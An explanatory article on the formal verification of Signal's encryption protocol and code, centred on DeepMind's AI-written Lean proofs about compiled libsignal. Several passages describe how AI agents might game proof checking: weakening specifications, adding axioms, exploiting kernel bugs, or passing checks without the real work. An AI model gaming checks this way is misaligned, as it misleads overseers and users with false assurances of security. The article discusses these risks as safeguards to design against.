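# Google DeepMind's Open Release of Its Signal Proofs and the Response of Signal and Researchers

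## The Signal protocol and what a machine-checked proof shows

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published proofs of security properties of the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. It announced that a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code had produced them. According to the technical report *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), the proofs contain about 6.5 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments.

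The Signal protocol is the set of rules by which the Signal messaging app agrees on keys and encrypts messages end to end, so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Google Messages also use the protocol, so billions of people rely on it. Signal's engineers implement it in libsignal, a software library written mainly in the programming language Rust. WhatsApp runs a modified copy of libsignal, and *From Specs to Apps* (Said, Morio and colleagues, 2026) reports previously undocumented differences between that copy and the original. A proof about libsignal therefore does not automatically apply to WhatsApp.

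### From the handshake to the ratchet

When Alice first writes to Bob, his phone may be off. They still need a secret key that no one else has, including the server that relays their messages. Signal sets up this key with a handshake called PQXDH (Post-Quantum Extended Diffie-Hellman).

Diffie-Hellman is the older half of it. Each person has a private key and a matching public key. Alice combines her private key with Bob's public key, Bob combines his private key with Alice's public key, and both arrive at the same secret. An eavesdropper who has seen only the public keys cannot feasibly compute that secret.

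To make this work while he is offline, Bob's phone leaves a supply of public keys on the server in advance. Kret and Schmidt (2023), in *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol*, set out what the supply contains: a long-term identity key, a "signed prekey" that the phone replaces every week or month or so, a stock of one-time prekeys, and further keys of a quantum-resistant type. Alice's phone fetches a bundle of these and checks Bob's signatures on them, stopping if any check fails. It then makes a fresh key pair for this handshake alone and performs up to four Diffie-Hellman calculations:

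- DH1 combines Alice's identity key with Bob's signed prekey.
- DH2 combines Alice's fresh key with Bob's identity key.
- DH3 combines Alice's fresh key with Bob's signed prekey.
- DH4 combines Alice's fresh key with one of Bob's one-time prekeys, if the server has any left.

DH1 and DH2 tie the result to the two people, because each of them involves an identity key. Alice's phone also picks a random secret, SS, and locks it with Bob's quantum-resistant public key. Cryptographers call this tool a key-encapsulation mechanism, or KEM. The session key is then

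SK = KDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ DH4 ‖ SS)

where ‖ means joining the values end to end and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns secret inputs into a key from which nobody can work back to them. Alice's phone deletes the intermediate values and sends her first message, encrypted under SK or a key derived from it, together with her public keys, the locked secret and a note of which prekeys she used. When Bob's phone comes on, it repeats the calculation and decrypts the message. It then deletes the private half of any one-time prekey that the handshake consumed.

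PQXDH includes the term SS because a large quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman. An attacker could record encrypted traffic today and wait for such a machine, but because of SS they would also have to break the KEM. PQXDH still relies on Diffie-Hellman for authentication, so an attacker who has a quantum computer during the handshake could impersonate Bob. Even if the attacker has no quantum computer, Alice can't know that the identity key is Bob's unless the two compare keys some other way, such as by scanning a QR code.

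SK seeds a scheme that keeps changing the keys that encrypt the conversation. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) describes the older part of this scheme. Each phone holds a "chain key". For every message, it runs the chain key through a KDF, which yields a key for that one message and a new chain key to replace the old one. This is the symmetric-key ratchet. A second ratchet turns when the conversation changes direction. Every message carries the sender's current Diffie-Hellman public key, and when a phone receives a new one, it generates a new key pair of its own, so fresh secrets keep entering the chain. The two ratchets together make the Double Ratchet.

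Diffie-Hellman is again the part that a quantum computer could break. In October 2025 Signal added a quantum-resistant ratchet, the Sparse Post Quantum Ratchet (SPQR). *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) explains how it works. The difficulty was size, because a Diffie-Hellman public key takes 32 bytes, while ML-KEM, the standard KEM that SPQR uses, needs a public key of 1,184 bytes and a reply of 1,088. SPQR splits these into redundant chunks and attaches one to each message, so the other phone can rebuild the whole from any large enough set of chunks. To stop the keys from changing, an attacker on the network has to block practically all the messages, which the users would notice.

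Signal calls the combination of SPQR and the Double Ratchet the Triple Ratchet. Each supplies a key for every message, and a KDF mixes the two keys into the one that encrypts the message, so an attacker has to break both ratchets.

### What a stolen key exposes

Suppose that Alice sends six messages in a row, numbers 58 to 63, and that just after number 60 an attacker, Mallory, copies every key on Alice's phone. Mallory has also recorded all the encrypted traffic and goes on recording it. Bob replies with message 64 and Alice answers with 65. Under the rules of the Double Ratchet, and as long as Mallory has no quantum computer, this is what she can read:

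| Messages | Readable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 60 | No | The phone has deleted their keys, and the KDF does not run backwards |
| 61 to 63, from Alice | Yes | Their keys follow from the stolen chain key |
| 64, from Bob | Yes | Its key depends on a ratchet private key that Mallory holds |
| 65 onwards | No | Alice's phone has generated a new key pair since the theft |

Messages 1 to 60 are safe because of forward secrecy, which keeps past messages secret if a key is stolen later. Message 65 and everything after it are safe because of post-compromise security, which makes the conversation secret again once the attacker has lost access to the device. Neither property protects old messages that the phone still stores in readable form.

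Mallory could use a quantum computer to work out each new Diffie-Hellman secret from the recorded traffic, and under the Double Ratchet alone the conversation would never recover. SPQR lets it recover, but more slowly. According to Connell and Schmidt, agreeing on one new quantum-resistant secret takes 38 chunks from one side and 34 from the other, so dozens of messages must pass each way. Signal could have sped this up by preparing several secrets at once, but its engineers found in simulations that this generally exposed more messages to a single theft, because the phone has to store the private keys for secrets it has not yet used.

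Stealing the keys on Bob's phone can also reveal the SK from an earlier handshake. If Alice's first message used one of Bob's one-time prekeys and his phone has since deleted the private half, the remaining keys do not reveal that SK. If the server had run out of one-time prekeys, they reveal it for as long as his phone keeps the private half of the signed prekey used in the handshake.

Whether post-compromise security holds also depends on how much of the system is analyzed. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026), in *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet*, proved it for the Double Ratchet with all its features, including out-of-order messages. But Signal also has a layer called Sesame, which creates sessions between devices and chooses among them, for example after a decryption error. Said and colleagues reproduced a known counterexample in which the conversation as a whole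 fails to recover from a compromise because of how Sesame works. This is consistent with the proof, which does not cover Sesame.

### Design, source code and machine code

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program meets a precisely stated requirement. For Signal, the proof can cover the protocol's design, its source code, or the machine code compiled from that source, which the processor runs. The tools and the properties worth proving differ between these levels, as PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* points out.

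A proof about the design covers the rules Alice and Bob are supposed to follow, so it can miss a programming error. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* gives the examples of a single arithmetic error or a missing bounds check. Apple found a programming error when it verified its own code for ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, although the scheme's design was correct. CyberScoop, a security news outlet, reported that the code lacked one computational step, an omission that would have silently broken the signatures and that ordinary testing would not have caught.

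A proof about the source code catches such errors but can miss changes the compiler makes. For example, forward secrecy depends on phones erasing old keys. To make a program faster, a compiler may remove an instruction to overwrite memory that the program never reads again. If that instruction was meant to erase an old key, the key stays in memory even though the source code is correct.

Machine code is the closest of the three to what happens on the phone. Chaudhuri and colleagues worked at this level, using AArch64, the instruction set of most phone processors. A proof here concerns what the instructions compute, so it can miss side channels, through which an attacker may learn something about a key from how long the instructions take or what traces they leave in the processor's caches. Nasrabadi (2025), in a doctoral thesis on verifying protocol implementations directly in machine code,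 treats such leaks as a separate problem.

Proving something about lower-level code does not by itself give a stronger result. A proof that a stretch of machine code multiplies two numbers correctly does not show whether Alice's messages are secret. Showing that requires connecting the machine code to a security property of the design.

### Specification, proof and kernel

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. Its user writes a specification, which states precisely what a program must do, and then a proof that the program does it. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails, so it does not matter who or what wrote the proof, or how long it is. In *Why Lean?*, a talk to people preparing Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal, Lean's chief architect Leonardo de Moura (2026) stressed that several independent kernels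 exist and that anyone can export a proof and check it again with another. Such rechecking matters more when AI writes the proofs. De Moura quoted the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing a check, are very good at finding ways to pass it without doing the work.

The kernel cannot check whether the specification is the right one. The specification is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. For a proof about machine code, this also includes the kernel, the mathematical description of what each processor instruction does, and the processor itself. Chaudhuri and colleagues put their trusted specifications and processor description at about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the length of the proofs. The kernel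 rejects any false step in the 6.5 million lines of proof, but a mistake in the 26,000 trusted lines can result in a valid proof of the wrong statement.

De Moura's talk contains a good example to practise on. A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, from the language C into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved this theorem about it:

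decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d, for every compression level ℓ and all data d smaller than 1 GiB

One GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, a little over a billion. The theorem covers every possible file within that limit, which testing could not do. It also guarantees that decompression always succeeds.

A program whose "compress" and "decompress" functions both return the data unchanged would satisfy the theorem, because the specification does not require the output to be smaller than the input. The specification covers only data that the program's own compressor produced, not damaged files or files that an attacker has built to cause trouble. It applies to the Lean version, so it does not cover errors in the original C code. De Moura described the result as a proof that the code is correct, which is a broader claim than the theorem. The test suite is useful evidence because it covers some of what the specification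 leaves out.

A valid proof is only as informative as its specification. If a specification required only that Mallory can't read Alice's messages to Bob, a messenger that discarded every message would satisfy it. A useful specification for Signal also has to require that Bob can read them.

### Symbolic and computational proofs

"Mallory cannot" needs a definition too, and cryptographers have two main ways of supplying one.

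A symbolic proof treats encryption and the other building blocks as perfect. A message m encrypted under a key k is an expression, senc(m, k), from which m can be recovered only with k. The attacker controls the network and can read, block, replay, alter and invent messages, but can do with them only what the model's rules allow. Programs such as ProVerif and Tamarin can search for attacks in this model largely automatically.

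Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages*, a small analysis from February 2026, covers the Double Ratchet and X3DH, the handshake that preceded PQXDH. It checks whether each of three messages stayed secret and whether the recipient could be sure who had sent it. All three stayed secret even when both users' long-term keys leaked at the end. The recipient could be sure of the sender for every message except Alice's first, and that exception is a known consequence of letting her write while Bob is offline. All six checks failed when the attacker could replace the users' identity keys with others at the start. An analysis like this cannot find a weakness inside the encryption itself, because it assumes there is none.

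A computational proof works with actual strings of bits and with probabilities. A standard way to define the secrecy of a key is a game. The attacker interferes with the protocol and then receives either the real session key or a random string of the same length, each with probability one half, and has to guess which. The attacker's advantage is

Adv = |Pr[correct guess] − ½|

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of zero. The proof shows that an attacker's advantage against the protocol is at most a sum of advantages against its building blocks, usually multiplied by factors such as the number of sessions. Anyone who could break the protocol could therefore also break one of the blocks. Braga's *PQXDH in Lean* formalises Signal's handshakes with definitions of this kind.

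The result is then only as reliable as the assumptions about the blocks. Kret and Schmidt list the assumptions behind one computational analysis of PQXDH, including that a certain Diffie-Hellman problem is hard, that nobody can forge the signatures, and that the hash function behaves like a source of random answers. The analysis also assumed that the signature keys and the Diffie-Hellman keys are separate, but in PQXDH Bob's identity key both signs his prekeys and enters DH2. When Kret and Schmidt last updated the specification, in January 2024, they noted that a full proof covering this double use was still needed.

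## Efforts to verify Signal before November 2026

### Proofs of the design

Millions of people were using Signal's protocol before outsiders had analyzed it in depth. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum made the first attempt with TextSecure, the Android app that became Signal. No complete description of its protocol existed, so they worked one out from the app's source code and asked the developers to confirm it. They announced their findings in a 2014 blog post, *How Secure is TextSecure?*, and published them in a paper with the same title (Frosch, Mainka and colleagues, 2016). They divided the protocol into a key exchange, a key derivation function and an encryption scheme, and proved each secure by hand.

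They also found a flaw, called an unknown key-share attack, which misleads people without revealing any message. In an example from *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and colleagues, 2019), Mallory tells Alice that Bob's public identity key is Mallory's. Alice, who is Bob's boss, writes "you're fired" to Mallory, who forwards the encrypted message to Bob. Bob's phone decrypts it, and he correctly concludes that Alice wrote it but wrongly believes she wrote it to him. According to the paper, mixing both people's identities into the key derivation would stop the attack. Signal's core protocol still did not do this when the paper was written, but an app can get the same protection by including, for example, phone numbers in its first messages.

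The Bochum proofs did not cover the ratchets, but a computational proof that Cohn-Gordon and colleagues first presented in 2017 did. Earlier definitions of a secure key exchange did not fit Signal because they assumed at most a single sequence of keys, while Signal's ratchets produce several connected chains. The team therefore modeled a conversation as a tree, in which a new Diffie-Hellman secret starts a branch and each further message extends it. The proof has five cases, one for each way Signal can produce a message key, and divides each case by which Diffie-Hellman private keys the attacker has not obtained.

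The team found no major flaw in the design. To make the proof work, they had to rearrange some of Signal's steps, and they ignored that the identity key also signs prekeys.

Kobeissi, Bhargavan and Blanchet made the first serious attempt to connect a proof to code, also in 2017. They wrote their own version of Signal in ProScript, a variant of JavaScript, and built a tool that turned the program into a model for ProVerif. They wrote a second model by hand for CryptoVerif, a program that helps construct computational proofs. They found that an attacker who has stolen a user's key might be able to impersonate other people to that user. But the code was not Signal's, and Said and colleagues point out that it omitted the symmetric-key ratchet and could handle only one session at a time.

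Later symbolic proofs covered more of the design, though each left something out. In 2023, Cremers, Jacomme and Naska added Sesame, the layer that manages sessions, to a Tamarin model. They omitted the handshake because they judged that Tamarin could not handle a complete model. In 2025, Linker and colleagues combined the older handshake, X3DH, with the Double Ratchet and proved that messages stay secret, but their model did not allow messages to arrive out of order.

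### What the analysis of PQXDH changed

Signal introduced PQXDH in 2023, and a machine-checked analysis followed within a month. Researchers from Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, and the French research institute Inria worked with Rolfe Schmidt of Signal to model the handshake in both ProVerif and CryptoVerif. *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* (Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, 2023) reported no serious problem in the design but several gaps in the written specification.

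One gap in the specification was that it did not require Diffie-Hellman and KEM public keys to be encoded differently as bytes, and ProVerif found an attack that exploits this. A malicious server sends Alice one of Bob's signed Diffie-Hellman keys in place of his KEM key. Bob's signature on it is genuine, so if both kinds of key have the same length, Alice's phone accepts the key and tries to encrypt the secret SS with it. The attacker can then probably guess SS. Sending a KEM key in place of the Diffie-Hellman key weakens three of the four Diffie-Hellman values. In principle, adding a quantum-resistant component could therefore have made the handshake less secure than X3DH. Signal's own users were not at risk, because in libsignal the two kinds of key have different lengths and each starts with a byte that identifies its algorithm.

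Another gap concerned the KEM. Cryptographers usually require a KEM to meet a standard called IND-CCA, which roughly means that an attacker can't learn anything about a locked secret even by having other locked secrets opened. The analysis showed that PQXDH needs more than this. The attack works as follows:

1. Mallory steals the private half of one of Bob's KEM keys. Bob has another KEM key that she has not stolen.
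2. She gets Alice to use the stolen key, and so learns SS.
3. She locks the same SS with Bob's other key.
4. She puts this new locked secret into Alice's message, changes the note of which key Alice used, and sends the message on. Bob's phone unlocks SS and notices nothing.

With one stolen key, Mallory could learn the quantum-resistant secret in all of Bob's later handshakes, even after his phone had deleted that key. She would still have to break the Diffie-Hellman part to get the session key. The attack fails against Kyber, the KEM that Signal chose, because Kyber mixes the public key into the secret. Some other KEMs that meet the IND-CCA standard do not. *Formal verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum key agreement protocol* (Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the work, defines the extra property that PQXDH needs and proves that Kyber has it.

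Signal responded by revising the specification, which now requires that encodings of different kinds of key never overlap and states the security properties that the KEM and message encryption must have. If the KEM does not tie its output to the public key, Alice must add that key to the data that her first message authenticates.

Signal did less about a third point. Bob's phone publishes a stock of one-time KEM keys and a "last-resort" key, which the server hands out when the stock is empty. His phone deletes a one-time key after use but keeps the last-resort key for a while, so a handshake that uses the last-resort key has weaker forward secrecy. Alice could not tell which kind she had received. Bhargavan and colleagues suggested that Bob sign the two kinds in different formats. In the January 2024 revision by Kret and Schmidt, he still signs both in the same format, and the text requires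 only that Bob be able to tell them apart.

The team then used ProVerif to prove secrecy and authentication for the revised protocol, and listed exactly which stolen keys would break them. They proved the same two properties in CryptoVerif under computational assumptions, for fewer combinations of stolen keys. They also proved forward secrecy against an attacker who records traffic now and gets a quantum computer later, and called the result the first machine-checked post-quantum security proof of a real-world protocol.

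The models contain one message from Alice to Bob and no reply. They don't include the deletion of one-time keys, so the proofs can't rule out an attacker replaying Alice's first message. *Security Analysis of Signal's PQXDH Handshake* (Fiedler and Günther, 2025) complements this work with a separate computational analysis that includes Bob's signatures on his public keys and calculates concrete limits on an attacker's chance of success.

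### How Signal verified SPQR

The PQXDH analysis began only after Signal had published the protocol. For SPQR, the quantum-resistant ratchet of 2025, Signal brought Cryspen in from the start. According to Connell and Schmidt, Signal's engineers implemented around a dozen candidate designs and modeled them in ProVerif as they went. The engineers could quickly see whether a design change broke a security property. Bhargavan (2025) writes in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that Cryspen helped with the first models and that Signal's engineers could then maintain them on their own.

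Signal also verified part of the Rust code with hax, a tool that translates Rust into F*. F* is a language for programs and proofs, and plays the same role here as Lean does in later projects. Much of this work was about "panics". A Rust program panics, and normally stops, when it reaches a situation its programmers have ruled out, such as trying to read the tenth item in a list of nine. Signal's engineers deliberately add checks that crash the app if one of their assumptions about the protocol is false. The F* proofs show that none of these checks can fail, and that some core functions compute the right result.

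Proofs about software go out of date when the software changes, so Signal repeats the translation and the proofs every time a developer uploads a change. If a proof fails, the build fails, and the developer has to fix the problem. Connell and Schmidt report that the fix is usually simple, such as stating a condition that a function's inputs must meet, or returning an error when a number is out of range.

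SPQR also relies on libcrux, Cryspen's Rust implementation of ML-KEM, the standardized form of Kyber. Cryspen had already proved that this code never panics, that it computes what the standard requires, and that secret values do not affect which steps it takes or which memory it reads. The last property guards against some side channels.

Connell and Schmidt describe the whole SPQR library as free of panics, but Bhargavan says the proofs cover only the core of the new code and that verifying all of Signal's code is "still some distance away". No one proved that the Rust code follows the ProVerif model. Instead, the engineers wrote the code to resemble the model closely so that a person could compare the two.

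### Checking the apps as they run

Said and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA research center in Germany, directly tested such a correspondence between a model and an app in *From Specs to Apps*, which appeared in September 2026. They used SpecMon, a program that compares a running app's behavior with a model. They modified Signal Desktop to report its cryptographic calculations and network messages to SpecMon, which raised an alarm if the app did something that no rule of the model allowed. They used the same rules, with some simplifications, for the security proofs in Tamarin.

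The monitoring checked the app and also led the team to correct its model. The team had started from the 2023 model of Sesame, but SpecMon rejected a normal run of Signal Desktop because the model lacked a Diffie-Hellman ratchet step that the app performs before Alice's first message. After this and other corrections, SpecMon accepted a mixed test with 995 observations of sending or receiving, and another with 7,007 observations of sending.

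The team then deliberately introduced errors into Signal Desktop. SpecMon detected when the app skipped the check of Bob's signatures, used a Diffie-Hellman private key twice, or sent a secret key in an extra message or field. It did not detect when the app hid the key in the text of an ordinary chat message, because the model allows a chat message to contain anything. The method can therefore find mistakes but can't protect users from an app whose makers want to betray them.

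The team used Tamarin to prove authentication and the secrecy of the first key for both apps' handshakes. For Signal, the secrecy proof covers an attacker who becomes able to break Diffie-Hellman after the handshake, as long as Bob's KEM key stays secret. The team did not prove forward secrecy for individual message keys.

The team found the undocumented difference by comparing Signal with WhatsApp Web. Signal sends read receipts as encrypted messages, which can advance the Diffie-Hellman ratchet. WhatsApp Web handles receipts through its server, outside the Double Ratchet, so its ratchet advances less often. If keys are stolen, a Signal conversation may therefore recover sooner than a WhatsApp conversation with the same messages. The team found no attack that exploits this and did not conclude that WhatsApp is less secure in practice. The November 2025 version of WhatsApp Web they studied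 also lacked PQXDH, which was already known.

Monitoring has the advantage of checking the real program, but it covers only the monitored runs, whereas a proof about the code would cover every possible run. SpecMon also can't detect information that stays in memory or leaks through timing.

### Signal Shot

Signal Shot set out to produce such a proof and connect it to the security of the protocol. Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) dates the launch to 20 April 2026. The project's three partners are Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO. Rolfe Schmidt represents Signal. The Beneficial AI Foundation, which the MIT professor Max Tegmark co-founded, organizes much of the work. The Lean FRO is a nonprofit with 20 engineers that develops Lean. At a meeting before the launch, de Moura compared the project to the Liquid Tensor Experiment,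 in which a team used Lean to verify a theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze, who had lingering doubts about his proof.

Cryspen co-hosted a workshop on software verification in Lean in Paris that week. In a presentation in the city on the day of the launch, Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, and his colleagues divided the project into stages:

| Stage | Task |
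|---|---|
| 1A | Describe the protocols and their attackers in Lean and prove security properties, for PQXDH, the Double Ratchet and SPQR among others |
| 1B | Translate Rust functions from libsignal and SPQR into Lean and prove that they are correct |
| 2 | Connect the protocols with the functions |
| 3A | Add session management |
| 3B | Combine the protocols |

Stage 2 would replace SPQR's comparison by eye with a proof. Stage 3A would include the layer that prevents some conversations from recovering after a theft.

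Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains how Rust code is translated into Lean in two steps. First, a program called Charon takes a simplified form of the code that the Rust compiler produces on its way to machine code. Then a translator called Aeneas turns each Rust function into a mathematical function in Lean, whose result is a value, a panic or a failure to finish. Aeneas can do this because Rust's compiler enforces strict rules about which part of a program may change a piece of memory. Runtime Verification, a company that plans to join Signal Shot, has used the same tools on blockchain software. Microsoft had used Aeneas to verify parts of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in the form its engineers wrote them.

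Tegmark and his colleagues showed what a specification looks like, using a function from curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for the elliptic-curve arithmetic behind Diffie-Hellman. Its numbers are too large for a processor to handle in one piece, so the library stores each number as five 64-bit pieces. The function makes the pieces smaller without changing the number that they represent, modulo the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Its specification in Lean says that for every input,

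value(output) ≡ value(input) (mod p)

and that the output and each of its five pieces stay below stated limits. The code is optimized for speed, so it is hard to see by reading it that this is true. In Signal Shot, people write such specifications and AI agents can write the proofs. Lean checks that the proofs are correct, and people check that they are readable and easy to maintain.

The work relies on two shared libraries. Mathlib contains more than 270,000 theorems of general mathematics, and the newer CSLib aims to be the equivalent for computer science. CSLib's steering committee includes de Moura and two people from Google DeepMind, Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri, according to a June 2026 talk by the Lean FRO. Chaudhuri is also the first author of DeepMind's report on its Signal proofs. So DeepMind researchers were helping to steer a library that Signal Shot depends on, although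 the list of collaborators Tegmark presented in April includes nobody from DeepMind.

Signal's size was a problem from the beginning. To verify a program, Lean has to work through it instruction by instruction, and with its standard tools the time this took grew faster than the program's length. The Lean FRO built a new framework, SymM. In a test on simple generated programs, the time SymM took grew only in proportion to their length. According to the talk, verifying something as large as Signal would be too slow without it.

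The work that the partners published in the spring and early summer belongs to Stage 1. The function from curve25519-dalek had a complete proof by April. The foundation's website also listed functions from libsignal and SPQR, including the arithmetic that SPQR uses to encode its chunks, and the April presentation included a request for help with their specifications and proofs. The site marks every place where a proof is missing or rests on an unproved assumption. By June, Braga had defined PQXDH's key agreement and its security properties in Lean. The definitions apply to any KEM in which Bob unlocks the same secret that Alice locked, as long as everyone follows the rules. Using them for Signal would still require a proof that the KEM code in libsignal meets this condition, which is a task for Stage 2.

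Other groups were making Lean more suitable for protocol proofs. In July, Jeanteur, Solitro and colleagues published a Lean library for symbolic proofs (*LeanDY*, 2026). They based it on DY*, an F* framework that other researchers had used to verify the Signal protocol, but applied their library to blockchain payments.

### From source code to the running program

Even if Signal Shot completed every stage, its proofs would be about Rust code. Charon and hax both read that code before the compiler has finished with it, so the proofs would not cover later compiler changes, such as the removal of an instruction meant to erase an old key. A mistake in the translation to Lean could also result in a correct proof about a slightly different program.

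Some Rust code does not translate at all. Programmers can mark a section as "unsafe", which lets it do things with memory that the compiler can't check. According to the Lean FRO, such sections account for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. Runtime Verification notes that parts of Signal's code use them heavily, and suggests examining those parts with newer tools before promising to cover them. Aeneas also has trouble with calls to outside libraries and with functions that work on many types of data. In its own projects, Runtime Verification sometimes dealt with this by rewriting the core of a function in simpler Rust and verifying that version. The theorem then applies to the original only if someone also shows that the two versions do the same thing.

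Of the efforts described here, only SpecMon examined a program as it ran, and it could check only the runs it observed. None of them proved anything about the machine code compiled from libsignal, which was DeepMind's starting point.

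## What DeepMind proved about Signal's code

### The program DeepMind verified

libsignal is a library, so it does nothing until another program calls its functions. On a phone, that program is the Signal app. DeepMind's team used a harness instead, a small command-line program named libsignal-cli that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. According to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the team took version 0.105.4 of libsignal and spqr, the library that contains the SPQR ratchet, and compiled them for 64-bit ARM Linux with the standard Rust compiler.

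The proofs cover about 560 KB of machine code, or 140,000 instructions, according to the Russian news report *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026). The two figures agree because every AArch64 instruction is four bytes long.

Because the team started from the compiled file, it did not have to trust the compiler. If the compiler had introduced an error that broke one of the security properties, the agents could not have proved the theorem about that property. But the results apply only to this one file. Compiling a newer version of libsignal, or the same version for an iPhone, produces different instructions, and someone would have to prove the theorems again for those.

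Even at this level, a proof covers only what its specification mentions. A compiler that removed an instruction to erase an old key would violate a theorem about forward secrecy only if the specification let Mallory steal leftover memory.

### How AlphaProof Code works

The researchers started from Signal's security goals and used an AI agent to help write them as specifications in Lean. Antipov names two models they used, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. People reviewed every specification.

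The review matters because an agent could make a hard theorem easier to prove by weakening it. For example, it could make forward secrecy almost trivial to prove by assuming that Mallory never steals a chain key, and Lean would accept the proof. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) discusses this danger for CryptoProver, a system that verifies Rust source code. CryptoProver starts from fixed descriptions of what a library's public functions must do, and its agent writes both the specifications of the internal functions and the proofs. The paper warns that when an agent writes both, a checker's acceptance does not show that the agent proved the intended claim.

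Lean also has to know what the processor does. DeepMind's team supplied a formal semantics of AArch64, which is a mathematical description of how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory. Take the instruction ADD X0, X1, X2, which adds the contents of two registers and puts the result in a third. Its description in any such semantics is that the new value of X0 is

(X1 + X2) mod 2⁶⁴

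and that the other general registers and the memory stay the same. The "mod 2⁶⁴" is there because a register holds 64 bits and drops whatever does not fit. By combining the descriptions of many instructions, a proof can establish what a whole function does for every possible input.

It is a long way from adding two registers to the secrecy of Alice's messages. The usual way to connect them is to prove two statements:

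1. Everything the program does is something that a model of the protocol allows.
2. Nothing that the model allows gives Mallory the secret.

Together the statements imply that nothing the program does gives Mallory the secret. Most earlier work on Signal concerned statement 2. For statement 1, Signal's engineers compared SPQR's code with its model by eye, and Said and colleagues compared Signal Desktop with a model during the runs they monitored. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

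A team of agents running on Gemini Carbon wrote the proofs on their own. Proofs about machine code require a lot of bookkeeping. For example, when one function calls another, the proof has to show that the second does not overwrite memory the first still needs. The proofs total 6.5 million lines of Lean, or about 46 lines per machine instruction.

Chaudhuri and colleagues call the last step gatekeeping. AlphaProof Code accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the specification people approved, so an agent can't succeed by changing the theorem. The kernel alone would not prevent this, because Lean lets users add an unproved statement as an axiom, or change a definition that a theorem depends on, and the kernel then checks the proof using that axiom or definition. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, advises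 readers to run several tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on Lean's acceptance of it.

The kernel can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found several in 2026, in Lean's kernel and in other programs that check Lean proofs. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a difficult proof. Breitner, who develops a proof checker, had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

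AlphaProof Code's agents also flagged some material for closer human review. VPNLab puts it at roughly 1% of the proof, which would be about 65,000 lines, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts it at 1% of "the codebase". The kernel had to accept the flagged proofs like all the others, so a flag does not mean that a step was missing.

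### The theorems

DeepMind proved ten theorems, according to VPNLab. They establish the following properties, among others:

| Property | What it means for Alice and Bob | Kind of proof | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | Nobody else learns the session key that PQXDH sets up | Symbolic | Gets a quantum computer in the future |
| Message confidentiality | Nobody else can read their messages | Computational | Has only ordinary computers |
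| Authenticity | Nobody else can send Bob a message that he takes for Alice's | Computational | Has only ordinary computers |
| Forward secrecy | Past messages stay secret if Mallory steals keys later | Computational | Has only ordinary computers |
| Post-compromise security | Messages become secret again after Mallory loses access | Computational | Has only ordinary computers |

Handshake secrecy is the easiest of these to spell out. Suppose that Alice completes a PQXDH handshake with Bob, and that Mallory records all the traffic and years later gets a quantum computer. The theorem is that she still cannot learn the session key SK. This can only be true under certain conditions, and three of them follow from the design of PQXDH:

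- **Alice has Bob's real identity key.** Otherwise she may be sharing SK with Mallory.
- **Mallory does not have the quantum computer yet when the handshake takes place.** Otherwise she could impersonate Bob.
- **Mallory does not steal the quantum-resistant secret SS, or the private key that unlocks it.** SS is the only input to SK that she can't work out with a quantum computer.

The way DeepMind set up the proof adds two further conditions. Because the proof is symbolic, the theorem would still be valid if somebody found a fast way to break ML-KEM, but it would no longer describe the real handshake. The work also excludes key generation, so the proof must assume that the private keys were random and secret to begin with.

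The computational theorems depend on stated assumptions about the building blocks. They cover PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet together, including the handoff of SK from the first to the second, which an analysis of the handshake alone would leave out.

These theorems can't guarantee more security than the protocol provides. In the earlier example, Mallory could read messages 61 to 64 even though Alice's phone did everything correctly, so a true theorem about post-compromise security has to state when recovery begins.

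Signal added SPQR to protect against attackers with quantum computers, but the computational theorems consider only attackers without them. The theorems therefore do not establish that protection, although the program DeepMind verified includes SPQR's code. Antipov also notes that some of the proofs account for quantum attackers but do not fully prove post-quantum security.

### Two old bugs

The agents found no new flaws in the parts of Signal they covered. However, the proofs could all have succeeded because the specifications were too weak to rule anything out. To test this, the team made isolated copies of the code and restored two bugs that Signal had fixed long before.

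One of the bugs caused the program to save an unsafe session state. The other interfered with a public key check when two users reconnected. For each bug, AlphaProof Code produced a proof, checked by Lean, that the faulty version violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

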